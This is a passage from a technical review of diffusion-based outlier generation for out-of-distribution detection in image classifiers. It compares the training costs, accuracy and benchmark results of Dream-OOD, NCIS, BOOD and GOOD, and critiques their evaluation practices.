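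Whatever the resolution, ID images and outliers should go through the same code for resizing, cropping and random augmentation. A simple test is to train a small network to distinguish 8 by 8 pixel patches of the original ID photographs from an equal number of patches of the same photographs after the encoder, the decoder and all the matching steps. Both sets have the same content, so if the network gets much more than 50% right, some trace of the processing remains.

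## Training the detector and what it costs

The loss that Dream-OOD, NCIS, BOOD and GOOD share adds an energy term, taken from VOS, to the classifier's usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}.$$

The first part is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the right class. It applies only to ID images, because outliers have no class. The second part is the average of −log D(x) over ID images plus the average of −log(1 − D(x)) over outliers, where D(x) is again the detector's estimate that image x is in-distribution. The detector calculates it from the energy:

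$$D(x) = \frac{e^{\phi(E(x))}}{1+e^{\phi(E(x))}}.$$

Here φ is a small three-layer network that takes the energy, a single number, and returns another number. It is trained together with the classifier. The weight β sets how much the second part of the loss counts.

At test time, Du and colleagues and Doorenbos and colleagues use the output of φ as the score, while Gao and colleagues drop φ and combine the energy itself with the k-NN distance. Dropping φ does not change FPR95 or AUROC as long as φ always decreases as the energy rises, because both measures depend only on the ranking of the scores.

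### Two images through the loss

This example uses a classifier with three classes, one of them leopard, and φ(E) = −E − 7 in place of the trained network. The table gives values for a leopard photograph and an outlier image of a leopard-print boot.

| | Leopard photograph | Leopard-print boot |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (10, 2, 1) | (6, 5, 1) |
| Energy | −10.0 | −6.3 |
| φ(E) | 3.0 | −0.7 |
| D | 0.953 | 0.336 |
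| Cross-entropy | 0.0005 | none |
| Energy term | 0.049 | 0.409 |

The total loss for the pair is 0.458 with β = 1 and 1.145 with β = 2.5. Most of it comes from the boot, to which the detector still assigns a 34% probability of being in-distribution. The gradient lowers each of the boot's logits in proportion to its softmax probability, so the leopard logit falls most.

The photograph also continues to change the classifier. Cross-entropy now has a gradient of only 0.0005 on the leopard logit, but the energy term pushes the same logit up with a gradient of 0.047, about a hundred times as strong. Late in training, most of the gradient from images like this one therefore comes from the energy term.

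That can reduce accuracy. Suppose the classifier gives a leopard photograph a probability of 0.9 for tiger and 0.1 for leopard, and D is 0.5. Cross-entropy raises the leopard logit and lowers the tiger logit. The energy term lowers the energy regardless of which class is correct, so it raises both logits, and the tiger logit more. With φ as above, it cancels 22% of the correction at β = 1 and 56% at β = 2.5.

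### The weight

Du and colleagues used a weight of 1.0 for ImageNet-100 and 2.5 for CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, detection was best at 1.0 and got worse at higher weights. Liao and colleagues used the same two values. In their own test, presumably on CIFAR-100, detection was best at 2.5 and again got worse at higher weights.

On ImageNet-100, Gao and colleagues found that as they raised the weight, detection improved but accuracy on the known classes gradually fell, so they settled on 2.5 as a compromise. Their results may differ from those of Du and colleagues because of the training schedule. Gao and colleagues start from a finished classifier and change it slowly, which probably limits the damage a large weight can do.

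A reasonable search would try weights of about 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5, and judge each by both detection and accuracy. It needs its own set of unfamiliar photographs, because picking the weight on the final test photographs will make the result look better than it should.

### How many outliers

Dream-OOD and BOOD use 1,000 outliers per class, or 100,000 in all. GOOD uses 23,000, or 230 per class.

Doorenbos and colleagues varied the number of synthetic outliers and found that the error follows a power law, so each doubling of the outliers multiplies the error by roughly the same factor. If each doubling cut FPR95 by a tenth, for instance, going from 3,200 to 102,400 outliers would take five doublings and leave 59% of the original error. The last doubling would add half the images but only a small part of the improvement. They conclude that a large synthetic dataset is key to good results.

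Ming and colleagues gained almost nothing from tripling their random outliers, but they already had 50,000 real photographs per pass through the data. The power law may partly reflect the harm from repeating the same outliers. If each batch pairs 160 ID images with 160 outliers, a CIFAR-100 run of 250 epochs (passes through the ID data) shows each of 6,400 outliers about 2,000 times. A network can memorise images it sees that often. With 100,000 outliers and the 100 epochs that Du and colleagues used, each outlier appears 50 times.

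Because the loss averages the two sets separately, adding outliers doesn't by itself strengthen the energy term. It only makes the estimate of what outliers look like depend less on a few pictures. If many of 100,000 images are near copies, they help less than 100,000 distinct images would. BOOD decodes about 40 pictures from each selected feature.

### Schedules and starting points

All four methods train a ResNet-34 with batches of 160 and a learning rate (the size of the training steps) that falls along a cosine curve, but their other settings differ.

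| Method | Epochs, ImageNet-100 | Epochs, CIFAR-100 | Initial learning rate | Weight β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 and 2.5 |
| NCIS | 20 | 250 | 0.001 and 0.1 | 1.0 |
| BOOD | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | 0.1 | 1.0 and 2.5 |
| GOOD | 50 | 200 | 0.0001 | 2.5 |

Where a cell has two values, the first is for ImageNet-100.

A learning rate of 0.1 is typical when training from random weights. GOOD instead fine-tunes a classifier already trained on the classes, at a learning rate a thousand times lower. Fine-tuning suits anyone with a classifier already in use, because it leaves most of the classifier's behaviour intact and allows many short runs. The published results can't show whether fine-tuning or training from random weights gives better detection, since GOOD also differs from the other methods in its outliers, their number and the score used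 at test time.

The table also shows that the NCIS and Dream-OOD papers report different training settings. For CIFAR-100, NCIS trained for 250 epochs instead of 100 and used a weight of 1.0 instead of 2.5. This weakens Doorenbos and colleagues' claim that their whole gain over Dream-OOD comes from better outliers, because that claim assumes the training settings were unchanged. They reused Du and colleagues' code, and its defaults may differ from the settings described in the Dream-OOD paper. Until someone checks this, their step-by-step comparison on CIFAR-100 is better evidence than the headline gap, because they ran every variant themselves.

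### Accuracy on the known classes

Outliers could make the classifier worse at its original job. For the diffusion methods, the effect is small.

| Training outliers | ImageNet-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.64 | 79.04 |
| Dream-OOD | 87.54 | 78.94 |
| NCIS | 87.24 | 78.86 |
| BOOD | 87.92 | 78.03 |
| GOOD | 87.16 | Not reported |

The largest drop in accuracy on ImageNet-100 is GOOD's 0.48 points, or 24 of 5,000 images if the test set has the usual 50 per class. On the same assumption, BOOD classified 14 more images correctly. On CIFAR-100, BOOD lost a full point of accuracy, and the loss is probably real because the standard deviation over three runs was 0.1. It may be a little larger, since Liao and colleagues also report 77.64% for the full method in their ablation.

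Bad outliers lower the classifier's accuracy. In Du and colleagues' comparison, an older method generates outliers with a GAN (generative adversarial network), an earlier type of image generator. Its classifier reached only 79.52% accuracy on ImageNet-100 and 70.12% on CIFAR-100, a loss of eight to nine points.

In use, the threshold and the choice of network both matter more than the differences between the diffusion methods. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images rejects 250 of those 5,000 pictures, many of which the classifier would have got right. With NCIS outliers, Doorenbos and colleagues reached an accuracy of 87.1% with the ResNet-34, 92.9% with a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and 94.3% with a ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network. The ViT and the ConvNeXt also detected unfamiliar images better than the ResNet-34.

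### Hours on the clock

Two papers give the time that Dream-OOD takes, and their figures disagree.

| Stage (hours) | Dream-OOD, from Du and colleagues | Dream-OOD, from Liao and colleagues | BOOD, from Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the encoder | 8.2 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Finding the embeddings | Not listed | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Generating 100,000 images | 10.1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Training the detector | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
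| Total | 26.8 | 16.66 | 16.72 |

Gao and colleagues cite Du and colleagues' figures as a total "exceeding 16 hours", although the stages they list add up to 26.8.

The encoder accounts for most of the gap. Du and colleagues measured time on ImageNet-100. Liao and colleagues measured storage on CIFAR-100, and if they also measured time there, its tiny images would explain the fast encoder. But then the detector should train quickly too, and their table lists the same 8.5 hours for the detector that Du and colleagues report for ImageNet-100. The extra time might come from reading 100,000 large outliers from disk and shrinking them in every epoch. If so, shrinking them once beforehand would save most of that time.

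Either way, BOOD's search for the decision boundary takes about six minutes, so the choice between BOOD and Dream-OOD shouldn't depend on cost.

Elapsed time is hard to compare without knowing the number of graphics cards (GPUs). Generating 100,000 images took Du and colleagues 10.1 hours, or 0.36 seconds per image, and Liao and colleagues 7.5 hours, or 0.27 seconds per image. At the 50 steps used for NCIS, each image takes 100 network evaluations with text guidance. Du and colleagues used RTX 2080 Ti cards, a consumer model from 2018, but don't say how many. If one card takes 5 seconds per image, which is a rough guess, they needed about 14. Liao and colleagues don't name their hardware in the main text, but a server with eight cards would match their time if each card took 2.2 seconds per image.

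The training hours look more like those of a single card. ImageNet-100 has about 130,000 photographs, so 100 epochs in 8.2 hours is 440 photographs a second, which one card of that type could plausibly manage for a ResNet-34. Adding the stages together may therefore mix one-card hours with many-card hours, and generation probably accounts for a much larger share of the compute than of the hours in the table.

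### What each method spends its time on

A post-hoc detector adds almost no computing time. Du and colleagues list 8.2 hours for such methods, but that is the time to train the classifier, which any user needs anyway. The energy score then takes one line of arithmetic per image. VOS and NPOS, which generate feature vectors instead of pictures, took 8.2 and 8.4 hours. Dream-OOD took 26.8 hours, 18.6 more than training the ordinary classifier. Almost all of the extra time went to training the encoder and generating the images. Training on the outliers added only 0.3 hours, which is surprisingly little if the network processes as many outliers as photographs.

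NCIS does not use the encoder, but embedding CIFAR-100 takes it 13 hours on eight A100 data-centre GPUs, which is 104 GPU-hours, or 7.5 seconds of GPU time per image.

This is because each photograph needs three gradient updates with 32 noisy copies each, or 96 forward and 96 backward passes through the denoising network. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward one, embedding one photograph takes as much as generating three. At the same rate, the 130,000 photographs of ImageNet-100 would take about 270 card-hours. The volume-preserving network adds only 30 to 40 minutes on one RTX 3090.

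Doorenbos and colleagues found that they could fit the class distributions to a fraction of the training images with little loss in performance. With 100 images per class, the embedding for a 100-class problem would take about 21 GPU-hours.

GOOD has no embedding stage, but Gao and colleagues report that guided 512-pixel images take about 5.7 times as long to generate as unconditional ones. They applied the guidance only once per step to save time, although the framework they use allows repeated rounds, which can improve the images.

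The GOOD paper argues that its total compute is comparable to that of earlier methods or lower, because GOOD needs about a fifth as many images. Its 23,000 images take as much compute as 131,000 unconditional ones, which is more than Dream-OOD's 100,000. Whether GOOD needs less compute than Dream-OOD depends on what "unconditional" means. If it means sampling with one network evaluation per step, each of Dream-OOD's text-guided images takes as much compute as about two unconditional ones, and GOOD needs about a third less in total. If it means ordinary sampling in general, GOOD needs about a third more, before counting the encoder that it avoids.

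For small images, the choice of generator matters more than any of the above. On CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues found that a 128-pixel generator needed about a tenth of the computation of a 512-pixel one and gave better detection on average.

### Storage

BOOD needs little storage beyond the 11.7 GB for its images. Dream-OOD's images take the same space, but its sampled embeddings add 2.9 GB. At 3,072 bytes each, that is about a million embeddings, or ten per image. Presumably the method stores candidates as well as the embeddings it decodes.

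Storing the outliers is not a serious constraint on a modern disk. A CIFAR-100 user can reduce the space further by storing them at 32 by 32 pixels, where 100,000 uncompressed images take 0.3 GB. Randomly choosing between two resizing methods helped NCIS, and saving both versions of each image keeps that option.

GOOD also needs storage after training because its test score uses the features of the training images. For 130,000 photographs with 512 ResNet-34 features each, these take about 270 MB, and the detector has to search them for every new image.

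### A budget for 100 classes

The following budget is for 100 classes with about 1,300 ordinary-sized photographs each, and one GPU that generates an image in an assumed 3 seconds. Timing a hundred images on the actual GPU will give a measured speed to replace that assumption. The training times are scaled from Du and colleagues' figures, assuming those were measured on one GPU.

The plan is to make 20,000 usable outliers, or 200 per class, by steering an embedding as in BOOD and filtering out pictures of known classes. With the leakage and filter errors assumed earlier, 72.5% of the pictures pass the filter, so the generator has to make about 27,600.

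| Stage | Amount | Card-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 100 epochs | 8.2 |
| Encoder for the embeddings | 100 epochs | 8.2 |
| Pictures of known classes, to set the filter | 5,000 | 4.2 |
| Outliers before filtering | 27,600 | 23.0 |
| Fine-tuning the detector | 5 runs of 50 epochs | 21.3 |
| Total | | 64.9 |

The work takes a little under three days on one GPU, plus an hour or two for a person to look through a sample of the images. The images take up about 4 GB. The five training runs test three values of the weight β with all 20,000 outliers, then the best value again with 5,000 and 10,000.

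It makes sense to measure the ordinary classifier's energy score after the first 8.2 hours. If it already meets the requirement, the other 57 hours are unnecessary.

Generating guided images, as in GOOD, would remove the encoder but raise generation time from 23 hours to between 66 and 131, depending on what the factor of 5.7 means. Cutting the denoising steps from 50 to 25 would roughly halve generation time but may introduce artefacts, so the detector should be compared on a small batch from each setting before switching.

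The runs with 5,000 and 10,000 outliers show whether to generate more than 20,000. Suppose FPR95 on the validation photographs is 50% with 5,000 outliers, 45% with 10,000 and 40.5% with 20,000. Each doubling cuts FPR95 by a tenth, so two more doublings, to 80,000 outliers, should bring it to about 33%. The extra 60,000 would take another 69 card-hours at the same filter rate, more than the whole budget so far. If the three figures are instead 42%, 41% and 40.5%, the money is better spent on different outliers or a larger network.

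## Measuring the gain on near-OOD and far-OOD images

Generating outliers is worthwhile only if the detector gets better at flagging real unfamiliar images. Most papers measure this by the average FPR95 over several test sets of real photographs. The table lists these averages for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. The first two rows are post-hoc detectors.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
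| Energy score | 80.19 | 48.68 |
| ReAct | 77.46 | 41.17 |
| Dream-OOD | 40.31 | 38.76 |
| FodFoM | 34.45 | Not comparable |
| GOOD | 19.50 | 17.68 |
| NCIS | 10.84 | 33.89 |
| BOOD | 10.67 | 35.37 |

GOOD's CIFAR-100 figure is for the 128-pixel generator. FodFoM has no comparable figure for ImageNet-100 because Chen and colleagues used a different set of 100 classes and a ResNet-50.

No method leads on both datasets. BOOD and NCIS are best on CIFAR-100, and the 0.17-point difference between them is well within their standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.8. GOOD is best on ImageNet-100 by 16 points. Gao and colleagues include NCIS and BOOD in their ImageNet-100 table but omit both from their CIFAR-100 table. With them included, GOOD would have come third there.

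### Textures and scenes

The averages hide large differences between test sets. Places and Textures show this best.

| FPR95 | CIFAR-100: Places365 | CIFAR-100: Textures | ImageNet-100: Places | ImageNet-100: Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 82.05 | 78.70 | 50.80 | 63.80 |
| k-NN distance | 79.62 | 73.29 | 65.83 | 12.92 |
| NPOS | 79.08 | 35.20 | 59.66 | 8.98 |
| Dream-OOD | 70.85 | 46.60 | 39.87 | 53.99 |
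| NCIS | 8.72 | 7.90 | 34.60 | 44.83 |
| BOOD | 40.55 | 5.10 | 33.33 | 51.88 |
| GOOD | 54.92 | 29.79 | 24.79 | 19.51 |

On ImageNet-100, the k-NN distance of an ordinary classifier detects Textures better than any of the methods that generate images. NPOS, which generates feature vectors, does better still. Gao and colleagues explain that Textures is easy to separate from the known classes in feature space, but that it is hard to generate images with similar features using Stable Diffusion. They describe GOOD as slightly behind NPOS on this set, although GOOD's FPR95 is more than twice as high. On Places the order is reversed, and the k-NN distance does worse than the energy score. Someone who mostly expects unfamiliar surfaces could therefore skip generation, which is more useful for detecting unfamiliar scenes.

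NCIS and BOOD have nearly the same average error on CIFAR-100, but only because the average includes Places365, which accounts for three quarters of BOOD's total error. Without Places365, BOOD's average would be 3.2% and NCIS's would be 11.4%.

Three of the five CIFAR-100 test sets (Places365, LSUN and iSUN) consist of photographs of scenes, but detectors treat them very differently. Dream-OOD accepts 70.85% of the Places365 images as in-distribution and only 1.10% of the iSUN images. Since both sets show scenes, this gap is more likely to come from how the images were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels than from their content. Resizing alone also changed the results of NCIS substantially.

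### Known objects in the test sets

Some OOD test images probably contain known classes. CIFAR-100 includes bed, chair, couch, table and bridge, and LSUN consists of scenes such as bedrooms, living rooms, dining rooms, classrooms and bridges. Du and colleagues write that the categories of every OOD set are disjoint from the known ones. They may have removed the bridge images, but bedroom images usually still show a bed.

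Known objects put a floor under FPR95. Suppose a share c of the test images show known classes, and the detector accepts 95% of them, as it does with other known images. If it accepts a share f of the remaining images, the measured value is

$$\text{FPR95} = 0.95\,c + (1-c)\,f.$$

If 10% of the images in an OOD test set actually belonged to in-distribution classes, a detector that made no errors on the other images would still have an FPR95 of 9.5%. If half of the LSUN images counted as beds, tables and other in-distribution classes, that detector's FPR95 would be 47.5%. BOOD's FPR95 on LSUN is 2.06%, and GOOD's is 6.09%.

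These detectors must therefore reject most pictures of bedrooms and dining rooms, even though these rooms contain beds and tables. Rejecting them may be reasonable, because a bed usually fills the picture in CIFAR-100 but may not in LSUN. The detectors may also be reacting to how the images were resized. Either way, a very low FPR95 on LSUN is weak evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects.

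The problem is smaller for NINCO ("No ImageNet-1K Class Objects"), one of the OpenOOD near-OOD sets for ImageNet, whose 64 classes resemble ImageNet's without overlapping them. For other test sets, someone can estimate c by checking which of a few hundred images show a known class. It makes sense to start with the images that the best detectors accept, because any known objects should be concentrated there.

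### The lead over ReAct

ReAct takes almost no work to add to a trained classifier, and on ImageNet-100 it lowers the energy score's FPR95 by 7.5 points. Dream-OOD lowers it by 9.9 points, only 2.4 more than ReAct.

| ImageNet-100 test set | ReAct | Dream-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 22.40 | 24.10 |
| Places | 45.10 | 39.87 |
| SUN | 37.90 | 36.88 |
| Textures | 59.30 | 53.99 |

ReAct did better than Dream-OOD on iNaturalist, and the two were about level on SUN. On Places, Dream-OOD leads ReAct by 5.2 points. Du and colleagues emphasise a 19.79-point improvement there over "the best baseline NPOS", but ReAct is a stronger baseline than NPOS on that dataset. The average AUROCs of Dream-OOD and ReAct differ by 0.4 points, which is as large as Dream-OOD's standard deviation over three runs.

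The newer methods have a clearer lead on ImageNet-100, where BOOD beats ReAct by 5.8 points and NCIS beats it by 7.3. On CIFAR-100, ReAct improves the energy score by only 2.7 points, and all five diffusion methods in the first table do far better than it does. The case for generating outliers is therefore much stronger on CIFAR-100, although resizing and known objects also make the results hardest to interpret on that dataset.

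Training on outliers can also improve a detector that already uses ReAct. On FodFoM's version of ImageNet-100, its outliers lowered such a detector's FPR95 by nine points. The papers on Dream-OOD, NCIS, BOOD and GOOD apply ReAct only to a classifier trained without outliers. Applying it to their own detectors would have taken minutes and shown how much the gains from ReAct and from outliers overlap.

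### One baseline, copied four times

The ImageNet-100 tables in all four papers give identical results for the post-hoc detectors, to the second decimal. Doorenbos and colleagues write that they took the baselines from the Dream-OOD paper because they used the same code and training settings. The energy score's 48.68% therefore comes from a single experiment, although all four papers report it. If that classifier was unusually bad at OOD detection, every later method would look better than it is.

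A second measurement for CIFAR-100 is very different. The first row of Gao and colleagues' table, labelled "w/o OOD", is for a classifier trained without outliers.

| CIFAR-100 test set (FPR95) | Energy score, Du and colleagues | "w/o OOD", Gao and colleagues | Dream-OOD, from both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 84.90 | 48.29 | 58.75 |
| Places365 | 82.05 | 65.24 | 70.85 |
| LSUN | 81.75 | 42.82 | 24.25 |
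| iSUN | 73.55 | 31.24 | 1.10 |
| Textures | 78.70 | 53.97 | 46.60 |
| Average | 80.19 | 48.31 | 40.31 |

Dream-OOD's outliers did not make detection worse on SVHN and Places365, although they appear to in Gao and colleagues' table. Dream-OOD started from a classifier with an FPR95 of 80.19%, while the baseline in the table starts at 48.31%. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have trained a better classifier, or scored the baseline row with their new test score instead of the energy.

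Dream-OOD halves its baseline's error on CIFAR-100, and NCIS and BOOD reduce the error to about 13% of their baselines. GOOD reduces the error to 40% of its baseline, a smaller relative improvement than its average of 19.50% suggests. The relative figures understate GOOD somewhat, though, because errors are harder to remove from a detector that already makes fewer.

The LSUN column may also mix two test sets. Gao and colleagues call their set LSUN-R, the version in which the whole photograph is shrunk, and place Dream-OOD's 24.25% in the same column. Du and colleagues write only "LSUN", which could also mean the version made of small crops of the photographs.

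The FodFoM row mixes networks. Chen and colleagues reported an average of 33.17% for a ResNet-18 over what appear to be six test sets, with 26.79% on the cropped LSUN images. Removing that set gives

$$\frac{6 \times 33.17 - 26.79}{5} = 34.45,$$

which is exactly the figure that Gao and colleagues list. Their own detector is a ResNet-34. The same calculation for FodFoM's ResNet-34, which averaged 44.62% with 71.38% on the cropped images, gives 39.3%. In this case the mismatch made the rival method look better than it would have on the same network.

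Copying errors are harder to find when nobody reruns the baselines. In the "w/o OOD" row, for example, the AUROC is 84.38% for both SVHN and Places365. The row's average is correct only if one of the two is 77.79%, so one entry is probably a repeat of the other.

### GOOD's new test score

GOOD's ImageNet-100 result reflects both better outliers and a better way of scoring test images. Gao and colleagues measured FPR95 after each change, so they tested three of the four possible combinations.

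| ImageNet-100 FPR95 | Energy score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 48.68 | Not reported |
| GOOD's outliers | 30.82 | 17.70 |

The outliers account for 17.9 points of the improvement and the new score for 13.1. The other diffusion methods score test images by their energy or by a number computed from it, so GOOD's comparable figure is 30.82%, its result without the new score. GOOD is still the best on ImageNet-100, but its lead over NCIS shrinks from 16 points to 3.

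The new score mixes the k-NN distance D(x) with the energy $\hat E(x)$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$G(x) = w\,D(x) + (1-w)\,\hat E(x), \qquad w = 1 - e^{-a\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{test}}\,\Vert\, q_{\text{ID}})}.$$

Here $q_{\text{test}}$ is the distribution of k-NN distances for the test images, and $q_{\text{ID}}$ is the distribution for a held-out set of known images. The KL divergence measures how much the two differ and is zero when they are the same. The constant $a$ sets how quickly the weight moves from the energy to the k-NN distance. The score relies on the k-NN distance when the test images lie unusually far from the training features, and on the energy otherwise. This suits the ImageNet-100 test sets, because the k-NN distance works better for Textures and the energy works better for most of the others.

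The weight depends on a whole batch of test inputs, so the detector can't score a single image on its own. It also depends on how many images in the batch are unfamiliar. The next table assumes, for simplicity, that each k-NN distance is either small or large, that 5% of known images and 90% of unfamiliar ones have a large distance, and that a = 1.

| Unfamiliar images in the batch | KL divergence | Weight on the k-NN distance |
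|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.38 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |

If 1% of the images a classifier receives are unfamiliar, the combined score is nearly identical to the energy score, and the 13 points disappear. Increasing a would help, but the best value of a depends on the share of unfamiliar images, which the user doesn't know.

In the main text, Gao and colleagues describe $q_{\text{test}}$ as the distribution for the test set. In the appendix, they describe comparing the ID images with the OOD images separately for each of the four OOD sets. If they set the weight that way, the detector had information about which images were OOD, and which OOD set they came from, before scoring them.

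That information helps even without outliers. If we take the better of the energy score and the k-NN distance on each test set, the ordinary classifier in Du and colleagues' table gets 28.67% on iNaturalist, 50.80% on Places, 47.60% on SUN and 12.92% on Textures, an average of 35.0%. This beats Dream-OOD (38.76%) and about equals BOOD (35.37%) without any generated images. The missing cell in GOOD's table might therefore be close to 35%, which would mean that the new score helps about as much without outliers as with them.

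A fixed weight, chosen once on a validation set and applied to every image, would avoid these problems. Gao and colleagues tested different weights and found the adaptive one more robust across the test sets, but they report no FPR95 for a fixed weight in the text.

### Larger networks

NCIS also improves when only the network changes. Doorenbos and colleagues trained three networks with its outliers on ImageNet-100.

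| Network | iNaturalist | Places | SUN | Textures | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 20.1 | 35.8 | 35.0 | 48.5 | 34.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 36.6 | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 12.4 | 32.2 | 25.9 | 18.1 | 22.2 |

Replacing the ResNet-34 with a ConvNeXt lowered the mean by 12.7 points. Training a ResNet-34 with NCIS outliers lowered it by 14.8 points relative to the energy score. Changing the network therefore matters almost as much as adding outliers, and much more than choosing between Dream-OOD, NCIS and BOOD.

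Most of the gain from the larger networks is on Textures, where the ResNet-34 does worst. The vision transformer (ViT-B/16) is no better than the ResNet-34 on SUN. The k-NN distance and NPOS also do well on Textures, so a likely reason for the gain there is that the larger networks have better features.

Doorenbos and colleagues don't report how the larger networks perform without outliers, so the table can't show how much of the 22.2% is due to NCIS. A ConvNeXt with the plain energy score might already come close. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* handles this better by testing its CLIP detector with and without the generated images on three networks. The images lower FPR95 by 8.5 to 11.1 points.

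The larger networks were probably also pretrained, since a vision transformer rarely reaches 92.9% accuracy when trained only on ImageNet-100's about 130,000 photographs. If it was pretrained on all of ImageNet or a larger collection, its training data already included many things outside the hundred known classes.

The ResNet-34 row has a mean of 34.9%, while the main results give 33.89% for the same network. This one-point difference exceeds the reported standard deviation of 0.6, so differences of a point or two between papers are too small to rank methods.

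### Near-OOD results

The main result tables for Dream-OOD, NCIS, BOOD and GOOD contain no near-OOD test sets. Yet most of these methods aim to produce outliers close to the known classes, and the argument for doing so is strongest for near-OOD images.

Yoon and colleagues ran Dream-OOD on the near-OOD sets to compare it with SONA. The table gives AUROC for Dream-OOD next to the energy score of a classifier trained without outliers. The CIFAR-100 row uses Tiny ImageNet as the near-OOD set. The ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1k rows give the average AUROC over SSB-Hard and NINCO. ImageNet-200 has 200 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k.

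| Known classes | Near-OOD: energy | Near-OOD: Dream-OOD | Far-OOD: energy | Far-OOD: Dream-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 82.76 | 80.56 | 79.77 | 86.91 |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.50 | 80.62 | 90.86 | 92.29 |
| ImageNet-1k | 75.89 | 77.03 | 89.47 | 92.50 |

Dream-OOD improved far-OOD detection on all three datasets. On near-OOD images, it lost about two points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 and gained one on ImageNet-1k. That gain came entirely from NINCO, as the SSB-Hard score was nearly unchanged (72.07% against 72.08%). The softmax score, the simplest of all, also beat Dream-OOD on near-OOD images, scoring 82.07% on CIFAR-100 and 83.34% on ImageNet-200.

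There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Yoon and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may have tuned Dream-OOD less carefully than their own. They also describe Dream-OOD as depending entirely on prompts that name outside classes or describe outliers, although Du and colleagues designed it to avoid such prompts. If Yoon and colleagues prompted the generator with leftover class names, they tested the variant that gave Du and colleagues their lowest AUROC.

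Their far-OOD results allow a rough check because three of the CIFAR-100 test sets also appear in Du and colleagues' table. The next table gives AUROC, with the improvement over the energy score in brackets.

| CIFAR-100 test set | Dream-OOD, Du and colleagues | Dream-OOD, Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 87.01 (+16.1) | 96.23 (+14.2) |
| Places365 | 79.94 (+3.9) | 87.43 (+7.9) |
| Textures | 88.82 (+10.0) | 90.34 (+12.0) |

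Yoon and colleagues' version did better than the original on all three sets, so it evidently wasn't weakened. The absolute values differ by up to nine points, but the improvements over each paper's own baseline differ by at most four. This is a good reason to compare improvements instead of final scores when the numbers come from different papers. The same runs also suggest a larger loss of accuracy on the known classes. Accuracy was 74.22% with Dream-OOD, three points below the ordinary classifier, while Du and colleagues report a loss of only 0.1.

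The far-OOD gain also depends on the known images looking like the training set. Yoon and colleagues' harder test adds images of known classes in unfamiliar styles to the ID set. On this test, Dream-OOD's far-OOD AUROC was 65.91%, compared with 64.59% for the energy score and 66.11% for the softmax score, so it lost almost all of its advantage.

Training on real outlier photographs doesn't reliably improve near-OOD detection either. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 79.62% on Tiny ImageNet, three points below the energy score. The k-NN distance of an ordinary classifier reached 83.34%. Only SONA and one method trained on blends of real images did better, both by less than a point.

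On the full ImageNet dataset, detectors trained without outliers can match or beat Dream-OOD. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples* reports that AugMix combined with ASH reaches an AUROC of 82.16% on near-OOD images and 96.05% on far-OOD images. AugMix trains the classifier on mixtures of distorted versions of each photograph, and ASH is a post-hoc method that simplifies the classifier's features before scoring. Dream-OOD reached 77.03% and 92.50% in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. The five-point near-OOD gap is approximate because the networks may differ and the first paper also counts ImageNet-O as near-OOD. Still, with a large labelled dataset, it makes sense to try this combination before generating outliers.

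Near-OOD detection remains difficult even with a model trained on web data. At the usual threshold, the CLIP detector fine-tuned on SynOOD's repainted photographs accepts 17.11% of far-OOD images and 71.68% of near-OOD images as in-distribution.

The 900 ImageNet classes left out of ImageNet-100 can serve as a near-OOD test set without collecting new images. They have 50 validation photographs each, or 45,000 in total. ImageNet's makers collected them in the same way as the known classes, so a detector can't separate the two by resolution or compression. After removing synonyms and subtypes of the known classes, one could test on the closest remaining ones, such as cheetahs and jaguars for a classifier trained on leopards. The training outliers must then come from a method that doesn't prompt with those names, or the test classes would no longer be unfamiliar.

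### Is it "in-distribution data only"?

Du and colleagues write that Dream-OOD generates outliers from only the ID data and the class names. Doorenbos and colleagues write that current approaches "rely only on in-distribution data" to build their detectors, and Yoon and colleagues write that SONA needs no additional datasets. All three groups use Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 5 billion images, 100,000 times as many as the CIFAR-100 training set contains.

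The generator's knowledge from outside CIFAR-100 goes directly into the outliers. CIFAR-100 has no class of boots, so a method that used only CIFAR-100 could hardly have drawn a leopard-print boot. The encoder that turns the class names into vectors comes from CLIP, which was also trained on web data. Gao and colleagues attribute the weak results on Textures to Stable Diffusion's training distribution and expect generators that cover a broader distribution to do better. That explanation makes sense only if the web images affect the result.

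As a description of the user's work, the label is fair, since nobody has to collect unfamiliar photographs.

Comparing Dream-OOD with ReAct, the energy score and VOS can be misleading. When those methods start from the same ordinary classifier, they use only the known photographs, so part of Dream-OOD's lead may come from the web data used to train its diffusion model and not from how it chooses outliers. It is fairer to compare Dream-OOD with methods that also have access to web data, such as a detector that uses CLIP directly or outlier exposure with photographs sampled from the web. Du and colleagues tested outlier exposure with 300,000 real images on CIFAR-100, and it had a worse FPR95 than Dream-OOD but a slightly better AUROC.

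Generating outliers without outside data is possible. The CIFAR-10 method that preceded SONA did so and still detected CIFAR-100 images well.

A direct test would be to train one diffusion model on the known classes alone and apply the same steering method to it and to Stable Diffusion. The detectors would then differ mainly in their generators' training data. Image quality would also differ, so both sets of outliers would need the same checks for artefacts. If the detectors trained on Stable Diffusion's outliers did much better, most of the gain would be due to the web data, and the steering method would matter less than the papers suggest.

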